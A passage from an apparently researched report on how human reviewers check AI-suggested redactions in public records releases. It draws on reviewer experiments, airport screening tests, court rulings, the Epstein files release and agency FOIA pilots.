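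The breakdown of the hours gives reason to doubt that recommendation. The second person took 19.55 hours to mark 700 reports independently but only 4.5 hours to check them, or about 1,900 words a minute. Nobody reads a medical report that fast, so she was probably looking at little besides the marks. The same two people produced the final version used as the standard, so a detail they both missed would not count as an error. An agency that wants a second review to find overlooked addresses will therefore probably have to pay for a second reading.

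### When two reviewers' errors are independent

Two reviewers' errors are independent if knowing that one missed an item doesn't help predict whether the other did. Their miss rates then multiply, so two people who each miss 20% of items would together miss 4%. This prediction can be compared with the results of two studies.

Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, had clinicians mark personal details in nursing notes. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomized trial in which 280 people picked out relevant research from article summaries. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* gives that trial's results for pairs of reviewers.

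| Task | Missed by one person | Missed by two, if errors were independent | Missed by two, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal details in nursing notes | 19% | 3.6% | 6% |
| Relevant studies | 13.4% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

The second person helped a great deal in both cases, but less than if the two people's misses had been independent. Some items are hard for everyone, such as a misspelled surname that looks like an ordinary word. The nursing-notes figure may be too low, because it leaves out any detail that the clinicians, the software and the final adjudicator all missed.

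AI highlights can make the two reviewers' errors even less independent. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer using the software finds 25% of the 400 sensitive records the model missed, leaving 300. If a second reviewer has the same highlights and the same habits, the two would still miss about 225. If the second reviewer instead worked without highlights and found 40% of the remaining 300, they would miss 180. So the second reviewer should not see the software's marks or the first reviewer's.

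The office also needs a rule for combining the two reviews. In the nursing notes, the team counted anything that either clinician marked, which reduced precision only from 98% to 97%. This rule works well for names and numbers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* found that every disagreement between two clinicians arose because one had missed a word, and that they agreed once someone pointed it out. The rule would work poorly for official advice, because it would have withheld 235 of the 447 paragraphs that two lawyers read from the Clinton files, more than either lawyer marked alone. A third person should settle disagreements over questions of law.

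Second reviews take a lot of time, so the choice of records matters. Reading a random tenth of the 95,000 unflagged records would take about 475 hours at three minutes each. If the first reviewer had missed 300 sensitive records, that tenth would contain about 30. A second reviewer who found 40% of them would prevent 12 wrongful releases, or one per 40 hours or so of review. Reading the 5,000 records just below the model's cut-off would take 250 hours. They contain 240 sensitive records, of which the first reviewer would have missed about 180. At the same 40% rate, the second reviewer would prevent 72 wrongful releases, or one about every three and a half hours, so the random tenth is useful mainly for measurement.

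### Planting known errors

People vary greatly in their ability to find what others miss. The clinicians reading nursing notes found between 63% and 94% of the personal details. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites earlier work in which a single person screening research missed between 0% and 58% of the relevant studies. An office can measure this for each reviewer by planting known errors.

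Airports routinely test screeners with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button if she sees something suspicious, and the system immediately shows her whether the item was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the projected image.

In records review, the office could plant two kinds of error. It could remove the AI's highlight from a Social Security number to see whether the reviewer still finds the number, or highlight a harmless passage to see whether she rejects the suggestion. The office would need to score these separately, because the first measures how well she prevents wrongful release and the second how well she prevents wrongful withholding. The system would also have to restore the correct marks before release, as the airport software does with the bag.

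The office could plant 50 errors to tell a reviewer who catches 80% of them from one who catches 60%. The better reviewer would catch 40 on average and the weaker one 30. Either count typically varies by about three through chance, so a pass mark of 36 would usually separate them. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in repeated independent tries, can be used to calculate how often this rule would misjudge a reviewer.

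| Planted errors | Pass mark | Reviewer who catches 80% fails | Reviewer who catches 60% passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 38% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 25% |
| 50 | 36 | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 71 | 1% | 1% |

About 50 planted errors of one kind are enough to check a reviewer against a fixed standard. Comparing two reviewers takes about 80 each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, because both scores are uncertain. If the office planted errors in 2% of records, a reviewer would see 50 of them in 2,500 records, or about 125 hours of work at three minutes a record. The planted records would take up only two and a half of those hours.

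Reviewers probably differ by less than 20 points, and planted errors vary in difficulty, so ranking a whole staff takes more planted errors. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than chance. When the average detection rate was below 90%, reaching a minimal reliability of 0.7 took about 100 test images per screener. A reliability of 0.8, which they recommend when a score has consequences for the individual, took 214 on average.

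Screeners found more of the projected items over time, perhaps because they had improved or had come to recognise the images. Most then scored near the maximum, so the test became worse at distinguishing between screeners. By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach 0.7. An office that reused the same planted phone numbers could expect the same problem.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in about 1,200 covert tests. Screeners who scored higher on the projected threats were also more likely to find these items, which is good evidence that planted errors measure real skill. But detection rates were lower in the covert tests, so the scores overstated how many real threats screeners would catch. Other research cited in the paper found that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. A records office could reduce this problem by planting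 errors that its reviewers had missed in earlier audits, and by occasionally sending a prepared file through the normal intake process.

Planted errors also make sensitive material less rare in records review, and they let reviewers find out when they have missed something, which otherwise seldom happens. But baggage screeners may come to assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no test item, and records reviewers might do the same. The method also works only where the right answer is beyond dispute. An office can plant a home address, but it can't fairly mark a reviewer wrong about talking points when two judges disagreed over whether the law protects such material.

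### Mixing unflagged records into the queue

If reviewers get flagged and unflagged records in separate piles, they will expect nothing sensitive in the unflagged pile. The office can avoid this by mixing both into one queue and hiding the flags. In the running example, one in 21 of the 5,000 records just below the cut-off is sensitive. Mixing these with the 5,000 flagged records produces a queue in which nearly one in five is sensitive. The reviewer then has no reason to relax on any particular record, and she sees sensitive material often enough to stay in practice.

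The Broiler Chicken protocol mixes documents in this way to measure a review after it ends. Using the method during review would add the 250 hours for the extra records. It would also require hiding the highlights on flagged records until the reviewer had decided, so she would lose their help in finding a phone number on page 31. An office could hide the highlights on only some of the flagged records, but a reviewer might then guess that any record with highlights is a real flag and any record without them is probably harmless.

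Mixing in single passages instead of whole records would take less work, but an unmarked paragraph can be hard to judge out of context. A sentence that names an inspector may look harmless unless the reviewer has read the complaint on the previous page. No published trial appears to show how well mixed queues work for records reviewers, and the case for them rests mostly on the evidence about rare targets.

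### Limits on pace and batch size

Attention declines with time on a task. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, reports that performance on tasks with rare targets often falls within the first 30 minutes, or within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding. It cites a study of airport screeners whose detection fell after ten minutes when they were busy. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

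An office could limit sessions in the same way and lose little more than the time spent switching between tasks. But the airport evidence comes from people watching a stream of images at a pace partly set by the queue of passengers, whereas a records reviewer can stop or reread a page. A break every half hour also wouldn't make sensitive records any less rare or easier to expect. About one in 240 of the unflagged records in the example is sensitive, so a reviewer spending three minutes on each record would work an average of 12 hours between sensitive ones.

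Speed limits are meant to prevent skimming. Neamatullah and colleagues report that in their earlier work, doctors removed personal details at about 18,000 words an hour, or 300 a minute. Clinicians on their project missed about a fifth of the details on average, so that pace does not guarantee careful reading, but it is useful as a warning level. A reviewer who clears long files at 1,900 words a minute is not reading them, and the office can detect this from the software's timestamps.

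A minimum time per page is a cruder method. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment was effectively a minimum, and it seems to have worked about as well as the other forcing designs. The same wait on each of the 5,000 flagged records would add about 42 hours. But participants in the experiment were waiting for a suggestion, so they had a reason to think about the answer in the meantime. A reviewer who has to wait 30 seconds before moving on may just look at her phone. Daily page quotas push reviewers to hurry, so a minimum time would probably do little good unless managers relaxed them.

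### Showing evidence, reasons and confidence

Review tools can show a reviewer why they proposed a redaction. Feith's *Redaction the AI suggests, and a reviewer signs off* describes a product that attaches an exemption code, a confidence score and written reasoning to each proposal, including the legal test it applied and citations to authority.

Whether explanations help reviewers catch AI errors depends on how much work they take to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reliance on AI as a decision in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem independently.

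By that standard, a quotation is an adequate explanation for most privacy redactions, but a legal argument about deliberative material is a poor one. To check the argument, a reviewer has to read the passage, find out whether it came before the decision and perhaps look up the cited cases, which is most of the work of deciding without the software. Accepting a well-written argument is much quicker. In Sandia's first experiment, accuracy was lowest when a wrong suggestion came with a score and highlighted terms.

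An AI tool that explains only why a passage should be withheld gives reviewers no argument for releasing it. It could instead show the best case for both withholding and release, including whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. Nobody appears to have tested this on records reviewers, and it would give them more to read.

Confidence scores are quicker to read than explanations but harder to use. In the meal experiment, showing people the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference compared with showing the explanation alone. Scores might still help by directing reviewers to doubtful passages, as a threshold directs them to doubtful records. This would work only if the scores were calibrated on the agency's own records, because an uncalibrated score of 95% encourages reviewers to agree without reliably indicating how often the AI is right.

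### One click for each redaction, or one for all

Interfaces also differ in what they require a reviewer to do with the proposals. In Feith's product, the reviewer must accept, edit or reject each one before the software applies anything. Editing is useful because a proposal can be partly right, for example when it covers a whole paragraph but only one sentence is private.

*FOIA Without Fear*, a page from the software company iDox.ai, describes a tool that lets a reviewer approve all the suggested redactions with one click. The reviewer can still check the output before finalising it by comparing the original and redacted versions side by side. Excessive redactions are easy to see this way, but an address that the software missed is much harder to spot because it looks the same in both versions.

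Most of the time in review goes to reading. At three minutes each, reading the 5,000 flagged records takes 250 hours, whereas deciding on them at ten seconds each would take about 14. One-click approval therefore saves a lot of time only if the reviewer also skips the reading, in which case she corrects none of the model's mistakes.

Requiring a decision on each redaction doesn't ensure that the reviewer thinks about it. A reviewer can press "accept" 5,000 times out of habit, especially if rejecting takes longer. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type a correction for each one they rejected. An office could make accepting and rejecting equally easy, or require the reviewer to pick the exemption before a redaction takes effect, so that withholding information also takes some effort.

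Batch approval makes sense for repeated items. If the same private phone number appears in 300 email signatures, the reviewer can approve its redaction once after seeing a few examples in context. Batch approval is also defensible for types of information that the tool has identified with high precision in a sample of the agency's own records. If 99% of the numbers a tool marks as Social Security numbers really are, approving 1,000 of them together would wrongly withhold about ten. At the 32% precision of the model in the example, approving 1,000 flagged records together would wrongly withhold 680.

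## Errors found after release

Wrongful releases are easier to discover than wrongful withholdings. If an office releases a witness's home address by mistake, the witness can see the error and has good reason to complain. A requester can't see what a redaction covers, so a wrongful withholding is discovered only if the requester appeals or sues and someone else rereads the passage.

Some wrongful releases also stay hidden, because people named in a file sent to a single requester may never learn that it was released. Complaints therefore show only the errors that someone could notice.

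### Why appeals are not an error rate

Federal agencies withheld something in roughly 669,000 requests in fiscal 2025, and there were 32,059 appeals that year, or about one for every 21 of those requests. Some appeals contest a fee or a search that found nothing, so requesters challenge an even smaller share of redactions.

If agencies released more in 30% of those appeals, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 9,600 denials would have turned out to be wrong, or 1.4% of the 669,000. That would be the overall error rate if every unappealed decision was correct, but the rate would be 30% if unappealed decisions were wrong as often as appealed ones. People tend to appeal when they suspect something, so appealed decisions are probably wrong more often than average, but the reversal rate doesn't show by how much.

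The outcome of an appeal is also a weak reference standard. The agency decides its own appeals, so when it upholds a denial it may be repeating the original mistake. It may also release a passage on appeal because the harm it feared has faded, in which case the first reviewer was right to withhold it.

### Recalling a mistaken release

Courts also disagree about individual redactions. Judge Pillard (2025) dealt with both kinds of error in *Human Rights Defense Center v. United States Park Police*, a decision for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The centre, a non-profit that reports on people in prison, had asked the Park Police for records of claims against the agency that ended in payments. The centre sued in May 2019 after the agency missed its deadline.

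The Park Police produced the records that autumn. It blacked out the names of three officers accused of harming members of the public and a fourth who was a witness, but mistakenly left in the names of two people who had brought claims. In 2023 the trial judge ruled that the agency could withhold the officers' names and that the centre could not use or share the two claimants' names.

In January 2025 the appeals court reversed both rulings. For each officer's name it withheld, the agency had said that the officer was fairly junior and still employed, and that the public would gain little from knowing the name. The judges found this repeated explanation too general to show a substantial privacy interest or foreseeable harm, and told the trial judge to order the names released. The redactions had stood for more than five years. An agency that lets software fill in a standard reason for every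 redaction would face the same objection.

The court held that FOIA gives agencies no way to recall information released by accident. The trial judge had relied on the inherent power of courts to manage their own cases. Pillard wrote that this power covers what a court needs to function, such as punishing contempt, and does not let judges fill a gap in the statute.

The government pointed to the rules for lawsuits, under which a party that receives a privileged document by mistake must return, set aside or destroy it. The court answered that Congress could have put a similar rule into FOIA but did not. This matters for checking methods borrowed from litigation, because a law firm that accepts a few missed privileged documents can usually ask for them back. A FOIA office in Washington can't, so it has reason to demand a lower rate of wrongful release.

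The judges expressed no view on classified records, which other laws prohibit anyone from disclosing, and did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a requester who publishes accidentally released records. They also acknowledged that another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, had in 2022 upheld an order to return or destroy such documents.

Gun Owners of America's *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Opening Brief* (2025) challenged a trial court's order restricting what the group could do with material that the federal firearms agency had released by mistake. In a supporting brief, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025) argued that the Park Police decision should have settled the matter.

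Agencies can ask for a document back after releasing it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Everything wrong with the FOIA process, in one single email* describes the Federal Trade Commission asking the group to destroy or seal a record, which the group refused to do. Even a binding order would do little once copies have spread, as they did with the Epstein files.

### A law with a 30-day deadline

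Jeffrey Epstein was a financier and convicted sex offender whom prosecutors accused of abusing dozens of underage girls. He died in jail in 2019. His associate Ghislaine Maxwell was convicted in 2021. On 19 November 2025 President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish all its unclassified records about both of them.

The law lets the department withhold victims' personal information, child sexual abuse material, images of death or injury and anything that would jeopardise an active investigation. It forbids withholding material to avoid embarrassment, reputational harm or political sensitivity. The department therefore had to avoid both improper release and improper withholding while working very quickly and in public.

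On the day of the deadline, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, promised to check "every single piece of paper" to protect victims, CBS News' *Epstein files live updates as Justice Department expects to release some records* reports. The Justice Department told Congress it expected to finish in about two more weeks. By mid-January it had released 12,285 documents, had more than 2 million still to review, and had just added about 80 lawyers to the effort, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it has over 500 people reviewing millions of pages*.

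Polantz (2026) reported in *DOJ pleads with lawyers to get through 'grind' of Epstein files* that the head of the criminal division had told his reviewers to reach 1,000 pages a day, which is 29 seconds a page over eight hours. Many pages were duplicates or held little text, but to finish a full page of 250 words in that time, a reviewer would have to read more than 500 words a minute, over three times the pace of the unaided reviewers in Glasgow.

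### What the reviewers had to do

The Justice Department's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files*, dated 4 January 2026, is the best evidence of the instructions reviewers received. Reviewers first decided whether each document fell under the law, then marked redactions and chose a reason for each. They had a confidential list of victims' names, and the review platform highlighted those names on the page.

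The protocol warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and pick out people who were not victims, and that it did not work on images or Excel files. It told reviewers to read the whole document. They also had to redact material that a list of names could not catch, namely relatives, employers or schools that could identify a victim, and the faces of almost all women in photographs.

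According to the Justice Department's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 30 January, more than 500 people did the first review. Then 40 specialist lawyers reread a sample of the files and reported common errors, including excessive redactions, so the first reviewers could correct other files.

At 1,000 pages a day each, 500 people would need 12 working days to read the 6 million pages that the department had collected. At that rate, the 40 lawyers would have needed about 88 working days to reread the nearly 3.5 million pages that it published, which probably explains why they only sampled them. Sampling works for finding mistakes that many reviewers make in the same way, but not for finding one reviewer's mistake on one page. The lawyers also looked for excessive redactions, so they could evidently see the first reviewers' marks and were not reviewing blind.

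A court order required prosecutors in New York to certify that they had protected victims, so they reread documents that contained a known victim's name, documents of especially sensitive kinds, and a random sample of the rest. In Florida, 36 lawyers reviewed their office's files, 10 others checked the redactions, and there was a third round of review to find sensitive victim information. The department wrote that almost all the manual review effort went into protecting victims, and that inconsistencies were still likely.

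### What victims found

The department published more than 3 million pages on Friday 30 January, six weeks after the deadline. That Sunday, victims' lawyers asked two federal judges to order the website taken down, saying that failed redactions had exposed nearly 100 survivors (Hill, *Epstein files*, ABC News, 2026). AP's *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (2026) reports that the exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs showing the faces of potential victims. A letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* review that found at least 43 victims' names.

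On Monday the department said it had removed several thousand documents and media files, blaming "technical or human error". Inquisitr (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that another letter to the judges gave the number as about 9,500 documents, which were taken down temporarily for more redaction.

Some of the 9,500 removals were precautions, because the department said that many of the documents victims and their lawyers flagged did not identify anyone on their face. The number also leaves out exposed names that nobody had reported or found by then, so it is not a count of errors. It can't be compared with the 3.5 million pages, because one document may have a single page or hundreds.

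The department gave several causes. After publication, victims and their lawyers supplied names and details that had not been on its list, so reviewers working from the list could not have caught them. The department also blamed the limits of its document system and the volume of files, which came from several offices over more than 20 years. It admitted that reviewers had overlooked some redactions, which staff found when they sampled documents to prepare the letter.

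In one paper file of more than 80 scanned pages, the reviewer redacted the victim's details throughout but missed her first name on one page. At 1,000 pages a day, an 80-page file gets less than 40 minutes. The highlighting may not have worked on the scans, since the protocol warned about images, though the department did not say so. People also tend to miss what they rarely see, and this was a single name among dozens of pages the reviewer had handled correctly.

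The department's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the organisation that made the mistakes and chose how to run the review. Outsiders would learn much more from the error rate in the department's own sample than from the number of documents it withdrew.

### What stayed hidden

The victims' lawyers needed two days to find the exposed names. Excessive redactions took much longer to find, and mostly people with unusual access found them. The department had offered members of Congress access to the unredacted files. A House Oversight Committee report of 10 November 2026 described an email about a torture video with the recipient's name blacked out, according to IBTimes UK's *Kash Patel Offers No Epstein Files Update 11 Months After Legal Deadline* (2026). Lawmakers who read the original identified the recipient as an Emirati businessman. An ordinary reader could not have told whether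 the redaction hid a victim's name.

Some disputes over withheld material are about what the law allows. The department redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, including the privilege for internal deliberations, although the law's list of permitted withholdings doesn't mention privileges. A reviewer who followed the protocol carefully could therefore redact a passage that a court would order released, and a second reviewer following the same protocol would agree with the redaction.

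Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Tells Lawmakers Epstein File Redactions Complied With Law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department defended its redactions to Congress in February. Katie Phang, a journalist and lawyer, sued in April, accusing the department of improper redactions, missing records and failing to publish the required log of its reasons. On 25 June, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to release certain disputed material or give a more detailed justification for withholding it. According to Common Dreams' *Ordering Release of More Epstein Files* (2026), Sullivan found that Blanche, by then acting attorney general, had conceded a violation, noting that Blanche had not responded to the substance of Phang's claims. The ruling is weaker evidence about individual redactions because the government had barely argued for them.

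*DOJ defends withholding more Epstein files after ordered release* (Deese, 2026) reports that the department continued to defend its withholdings and asked for 60 more days. Sullivan then demanded unredacted copies to check its reasons himself. According to former US attorney Joyce Vance's *An Important Epstein Files Update*, he asked for eight emails and two other documents in which the department said the hidden names belonged to victims or law-enforcement staff. A judge rereading the originals is a much better test than an agency's own assurance, but Sullivan was checking about ten documents that the plaintiff had picked, out of 3.5 million pages.

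In mid-November he ordered the department to publish withheld FBI interview notes within 14 days, according to RadarOnline's *Trump's DOJ Launches Fresh Appeal in Explosive Epstein Records Battle* (2026). The notes concern a woman who accuses President Trump of abusing her when she was 13, which he denies. The government's lawyers had argued that some of the disputed redactions protected victims who had requested them.

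The largest group of withheld records was documents in foreign languages, which involved no redaction decisions. Reviewers tagged these documents, and the department left them unpublished because its first-level reviewers couldn't judge whether the law covered them. It has not said how many there are. IBTimes UK's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review* (2026) reports that survivors and advocacy groups put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Sullivan ordered a review to begin by 2 July and, when that didn't happen, by 24 September. The department appealed, and on 28 October the D.C. Circuit refused to put the review on hold. Nine months after the main release, the two sides were still disputing whether the review had to begin.

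### What is known about the software

The January accounts describe people doing the review. *Justice Department expects to release its Epstein files soon, top officials say* (Rose, 2026) reported that the department told the judges about manual review by hundreds of lawyers, agents and others. But the protocol refers only to a "review platform".

In a November 2026 declaration in Phang's case, the department identified the platform as Everlaw, which lawyers use to review documents and which offers generative AI tools. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) reports that the filings include instructions for applying redactions in batches and for changing or removing them, and that the declaration describes a second round of review. It was unclear whether reviewers used Everlaw's AI features.

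Phang (2026) went further, writing on Substack that Blanche had admitted that the department used AI software to redact and withhold documents. The reported filings don't establish that, because a platform can offer AI features that nobody turns on, and people can apply redactions in batches without AI.

Phang also asked why the department had blacked out one of Epstein's email addresses. The January protocol told reviewers to leave his email addresses visible. A reviewer may have ignored the instruction, or a batch redaction may have covered more than it should have. The redaction may also predate the review, since the department published some documents with redactions already in place when it obtained them.

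Sullivan had ordered the department to file its administrative record, the documents behind its decisions, by 1 December. Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ's Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026) reports that the department had done so by 27 November. The article relies on Michael Popok, a trial lawyer and podcast host who is critical of the department. He said the record was a page and a half long, which sounds like a list of contents, and consisted mostly of public laws, court filings and a couple of short memos. He also said it did not list nine training videos. If his description is right, the record contains little about instructions or quality checks beyond what the department published in January.

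Popok also disputed that the declaration was properly sworn, although Raw Story's earlier article had called it sworn. He argued that the department had probably translated the foreign-language files, because Everlaw can do so in bulk. This argument has the same weakness as Phang's, since a feature's existence doesn't show that the department used it.

Hundreds of reviewers, a second round of review and extra checks on victims' names did not prevent errors that outsiders found within two days of the release. The release can't show whether AI made the review better or worse, because nobody outside the department knows what part AI played, if any, and no comparable group reviewed the same files without it. The human error rate is also unknown, because nobody has published how many names the reviewers redacted correctly.

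### Remedies after the fact

The government has argued that Phang had no right to sue because Congress didn't include one in the law. In early December 2026 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 4 for a bill that would let state attorneys general and Epstein's victims sue over the records, according to RadarOnline's *House Passes New Bill to Compel Release of More Jeffrey Epstein Files* (2026). The Senate had not yet voted. Representative Thomas Massie, who sponsored the original law, claims that the department still holds about 3 million unpublished files. The department says that it has complied, and in its January letter it attributed the gap between the pages it collected and those it released largely to duplicates and unrelated material. The department objects that the new bill would force it to violate court orders and reveal victims' names.

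Victims whose details the department exposed can instead sue under the Privacy Act of 1974, as five survivors have done. IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let their claim go ahead on 24 November. She has not ruled that the department broke the law. The survivors also allege that Google's AI Mode and xAI's Grok kept repeating their personal information after the government had removed much of it. The companies face separate claims, which no court has decided. If the allegation is true, removing documents from the official website did not stop other systems from repeating information they had already taken from them.

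To win against the government, the survivors must show that it acted wilfully or intentionally. The department says that Congress gave it a "herculean task" and that it made some mistakes. A reviewer who overlooks one first name in an 80-page file has probably not acted wilfully, so the survivors' case focuses on the people who ran the review. The survivors allege that these officials put speed ahead of privacy and ignored requests to remove sensitive information. DeMarchi found this plausible enough for the case to proceed, and consistent with the government's own account of an impossible deadline.

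## The claim that a person reviews every AI recommendation

Agencies that add AI to records review usually promise that employees will check its recommendations. *The US Government Plans To Use AI To Help Redact Documents* (Dent, 2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), plans to have Google's AI recommend redactions in 100,000 to 140,000 FOIA requests and have staff review the recommendations. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that found similar plans elsewhere. The Interior Department is using tools from Microsoft, the Justice Department is using tools from Veritone, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing its own tool, FRED, with a contractor. The *Post* found that employees still review every AI recommendation.

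When an agency says that a person reviews every AI recommendation, it implies that the AI's errors will never reach the public. That holds only if the reviewer sees every recommendation, has the time, knowledge and authority to reject it, and does reject it when it is wrong. Agencies rarely spell out these conditions, and any of them can fail. They must hold for needless redactions as well as for exposed addresses, because if an analyst approves a needless redaction, the public cannot read a passage that should have been released.

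### Recommendations the AI never makes

HHS makes this claim most plainly in its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, which states that "All SI suggestions are reviewed and approved by human analysts." SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. CBP's internal directive on AI is a little weaker. It says staff "should review and verify" AI-generated content before sharing or acting on it, according to Fast Company's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI*.

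A redaction tool makes suggestions only for the passages it would hide. An analyst could therefore review every suggestion, as promised, and still never look at the line where the tool missed a home address. This kind of review protects requesters from needless redactions much better than it protects the people named in the files.

Agencies can reply that analysts read whole pages and not just the software's marks. HHS says the software does most of the first review and analysts make the "nuanced judgement calls" at a second level. If those analysts read every line, they are doing more than the promise requires. But HHS also reports a test on 13,089 pages in which no name, address or identifying number stayed visible "in the pages manually reviewed", which implies that people did not review all of them. That may be reasonable for a test, since the department doesn't say it released those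 pages.

The search step has the same gap. FedScoop reports that, according to a 2024 DHS privacy analysis, RelativityOne, which CBP's FOIA division uses, can "independently" tag documents as relevant or not. If analysts read only the documents tagged relevant, nobody sees the rest, and the requester gets fewer records without knowing it. The analysis describes what the platform can do, but it doesn't establish that CBP leaves the tags unchecked.

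### Minutes per request

The table uses Dent's figures for CBP to estimate how long a person could spend on each request. The number of CBP reviewers doesn't appear to be public, so the estimates cover several possible numbers. They assume that the 100,000 to 140,000 requests are one year's work and that each reviewer spends 1,700 hours a year doing nothing but reading.

| Reviewers | Minutes each, 100,000 requests | Minutes each, 140,000 requests |
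| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 26 | 18 |
| 50 | 51 | 36 |
| 100 | 102 | 73 |
| 300 | 306 | 219 |

These are upper limits, because FOIA staff also search for records, write letters and answer questions. In fiscal 2025, the government as a whole had 4,823 full-time FOIA staff and processed about 1.6 million requests, an average of roughly five hours per request for all steps.

CBP itself has given an indication of how long careful reading takes. Harold, in *According to U.S. CBP, this is what 'the greatest amount of information*, describes asking the agency for details of 557 vehicle collisions near San Diego. CBP refused, in part because the case files ran to between 389,900 and 835,500 pages and would take "at minimum 10 to 15 years" to review. If one person did that work full time, the estimate implies two to three minutes a page. (The letter didn't give the number of staff, and with more of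 them the time per page would be longer.)

At three minutes a page, 50 reviewers could read between 12 and 17 pages per request. That may be enough for many requests, because people often ask DHS for their own immigration or border records, and a file of standard forms is quick to check. It is far too few for one of the collision files, which run to at least 700 pages and would each take 35 hours or more to read.

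In HHS's test, the software made 148,813 redactions on the 13,089 pages, about 11 a page, in just over eight hours. An analyst who spent five seconds approving or rejecting each one would need about 207 hours, or 26 working days, without reading anything else on the page. In another case, the software went through a spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in two and a half minutes, and a person who glanced at each cell for one second would need nearly five hours. HHS presents the larger test as many days of human work "completed in a single day". It can't claim both that time saving and a person's approval of each redaction unless it had a couple of dozen analysts working at once or let them approve repeated names in batches.

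The agencies' best answer is that the software does the tedious marking, which leaves analysts more time for difficult passages. The experiments with law students partly support this, since students with AI help saved between a quarter and a third of their time without losing accuracy. But an agency may instead use the saved time to process more requests. DHS began fiscal 2025 with 221,068 pending requests and ended it with 245,572, although it processed almost as many as it received. A manager with that backlog has a strong reason to put the saved time toward reducing it.

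Some departments have lost far more of their FOIA staff than the government as a whole. The FOIA Advisory Committee reports losses of 54% at the Department of Education, 39% at the Treasury and 36% at Veterans Affairs.

Without AI, agencies might not read the pages at all. CBP refused the collision request because reading the files would take too long, and UK law lets authorities refuse requests on similar grounds. I find this a much stronger argument for the software than the promise of human review. An agency could say openly that it will check some pages lightly because otherwise it would release none of them, and the public could then judge whether that is acceptable.

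### What reviewers know, and whether they can say no

A reviewer needs to know the law and the tool's weaknesses. The best evidence on training is *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (Chen, 2025). Chen sent freedom-of-information requests to 44 UK public bodies in government, health care and higher education, asking how they redact documents and train their staff. Only one was actively using AI for redaction. Half replied that they held no information on a formal redaction policy. Chen also found that training was weak, and names poor record-keeping and a lack of standard guidelines and specialised training as the main barriers to using AI well.

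The method avoids the polished answers that officials might give in an interview, because a public body has to disclose the records it holds. But it can't detect unwritten practices. An office that trains each new recruit by having an experienced officer sit next to them for a month would also answer "information not held". Chen chose the 44 bodies deliberately rather than at random, so the 50% figure doesn't describe UK public bodies in general. Still, a body without a written policy has no agreed standard for deciding whether the AI's redaction or the reviewer's is correct.

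The tool's weaknesses are harder for reviewers to learn than the policy. Chen cites research by Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, which found that software for masking personal details missed names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people more often than other names. A reviewer who knew this could slow down on such names. Without that knowledge, and with no warning on the screen, she would expose those people more often than others.

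A reviewer's authority to reject an AI recommendation is easier to establish, at least on paper. FOIA requires agencies to name the people responsible for a denial, and no agency has announced that its staff must accept the software's recommendations. Pressure to accept them is more likely to come from quotas. The reviewers of the Epstein files had full authority to redact or release a line, but they also had a target of 1,000 pages a day.

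### Green's critique and the replies to it

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, made the general case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human review. Some prohibit decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials are free to disagree with the software, and others require the official's role to be "meaningful".

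Green's first objection is empirical. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice, override good advice and judge an algorithm's quality poorly. His second objection is political and depends on the first. If the check doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts blame from the vendor and the officials who chose the tool to the employee who clicked "accept".

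Green proposes that agencies justify a tool before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and then submit the justification for public review and approval. An agency considering a redaction tool would test whether analysts catch its mistakes and publish the result before using the tool on any request.

The experiments described earlier support his first objection only in part. Wrong suggestions misled people in several of them, but the law students who checked debt cases corrected some of their assistant's errors, so "unable" is too strong. People seem able to catch errors when the evidence is in front of them and quick to check, but they seem much less able to find what the software missed.

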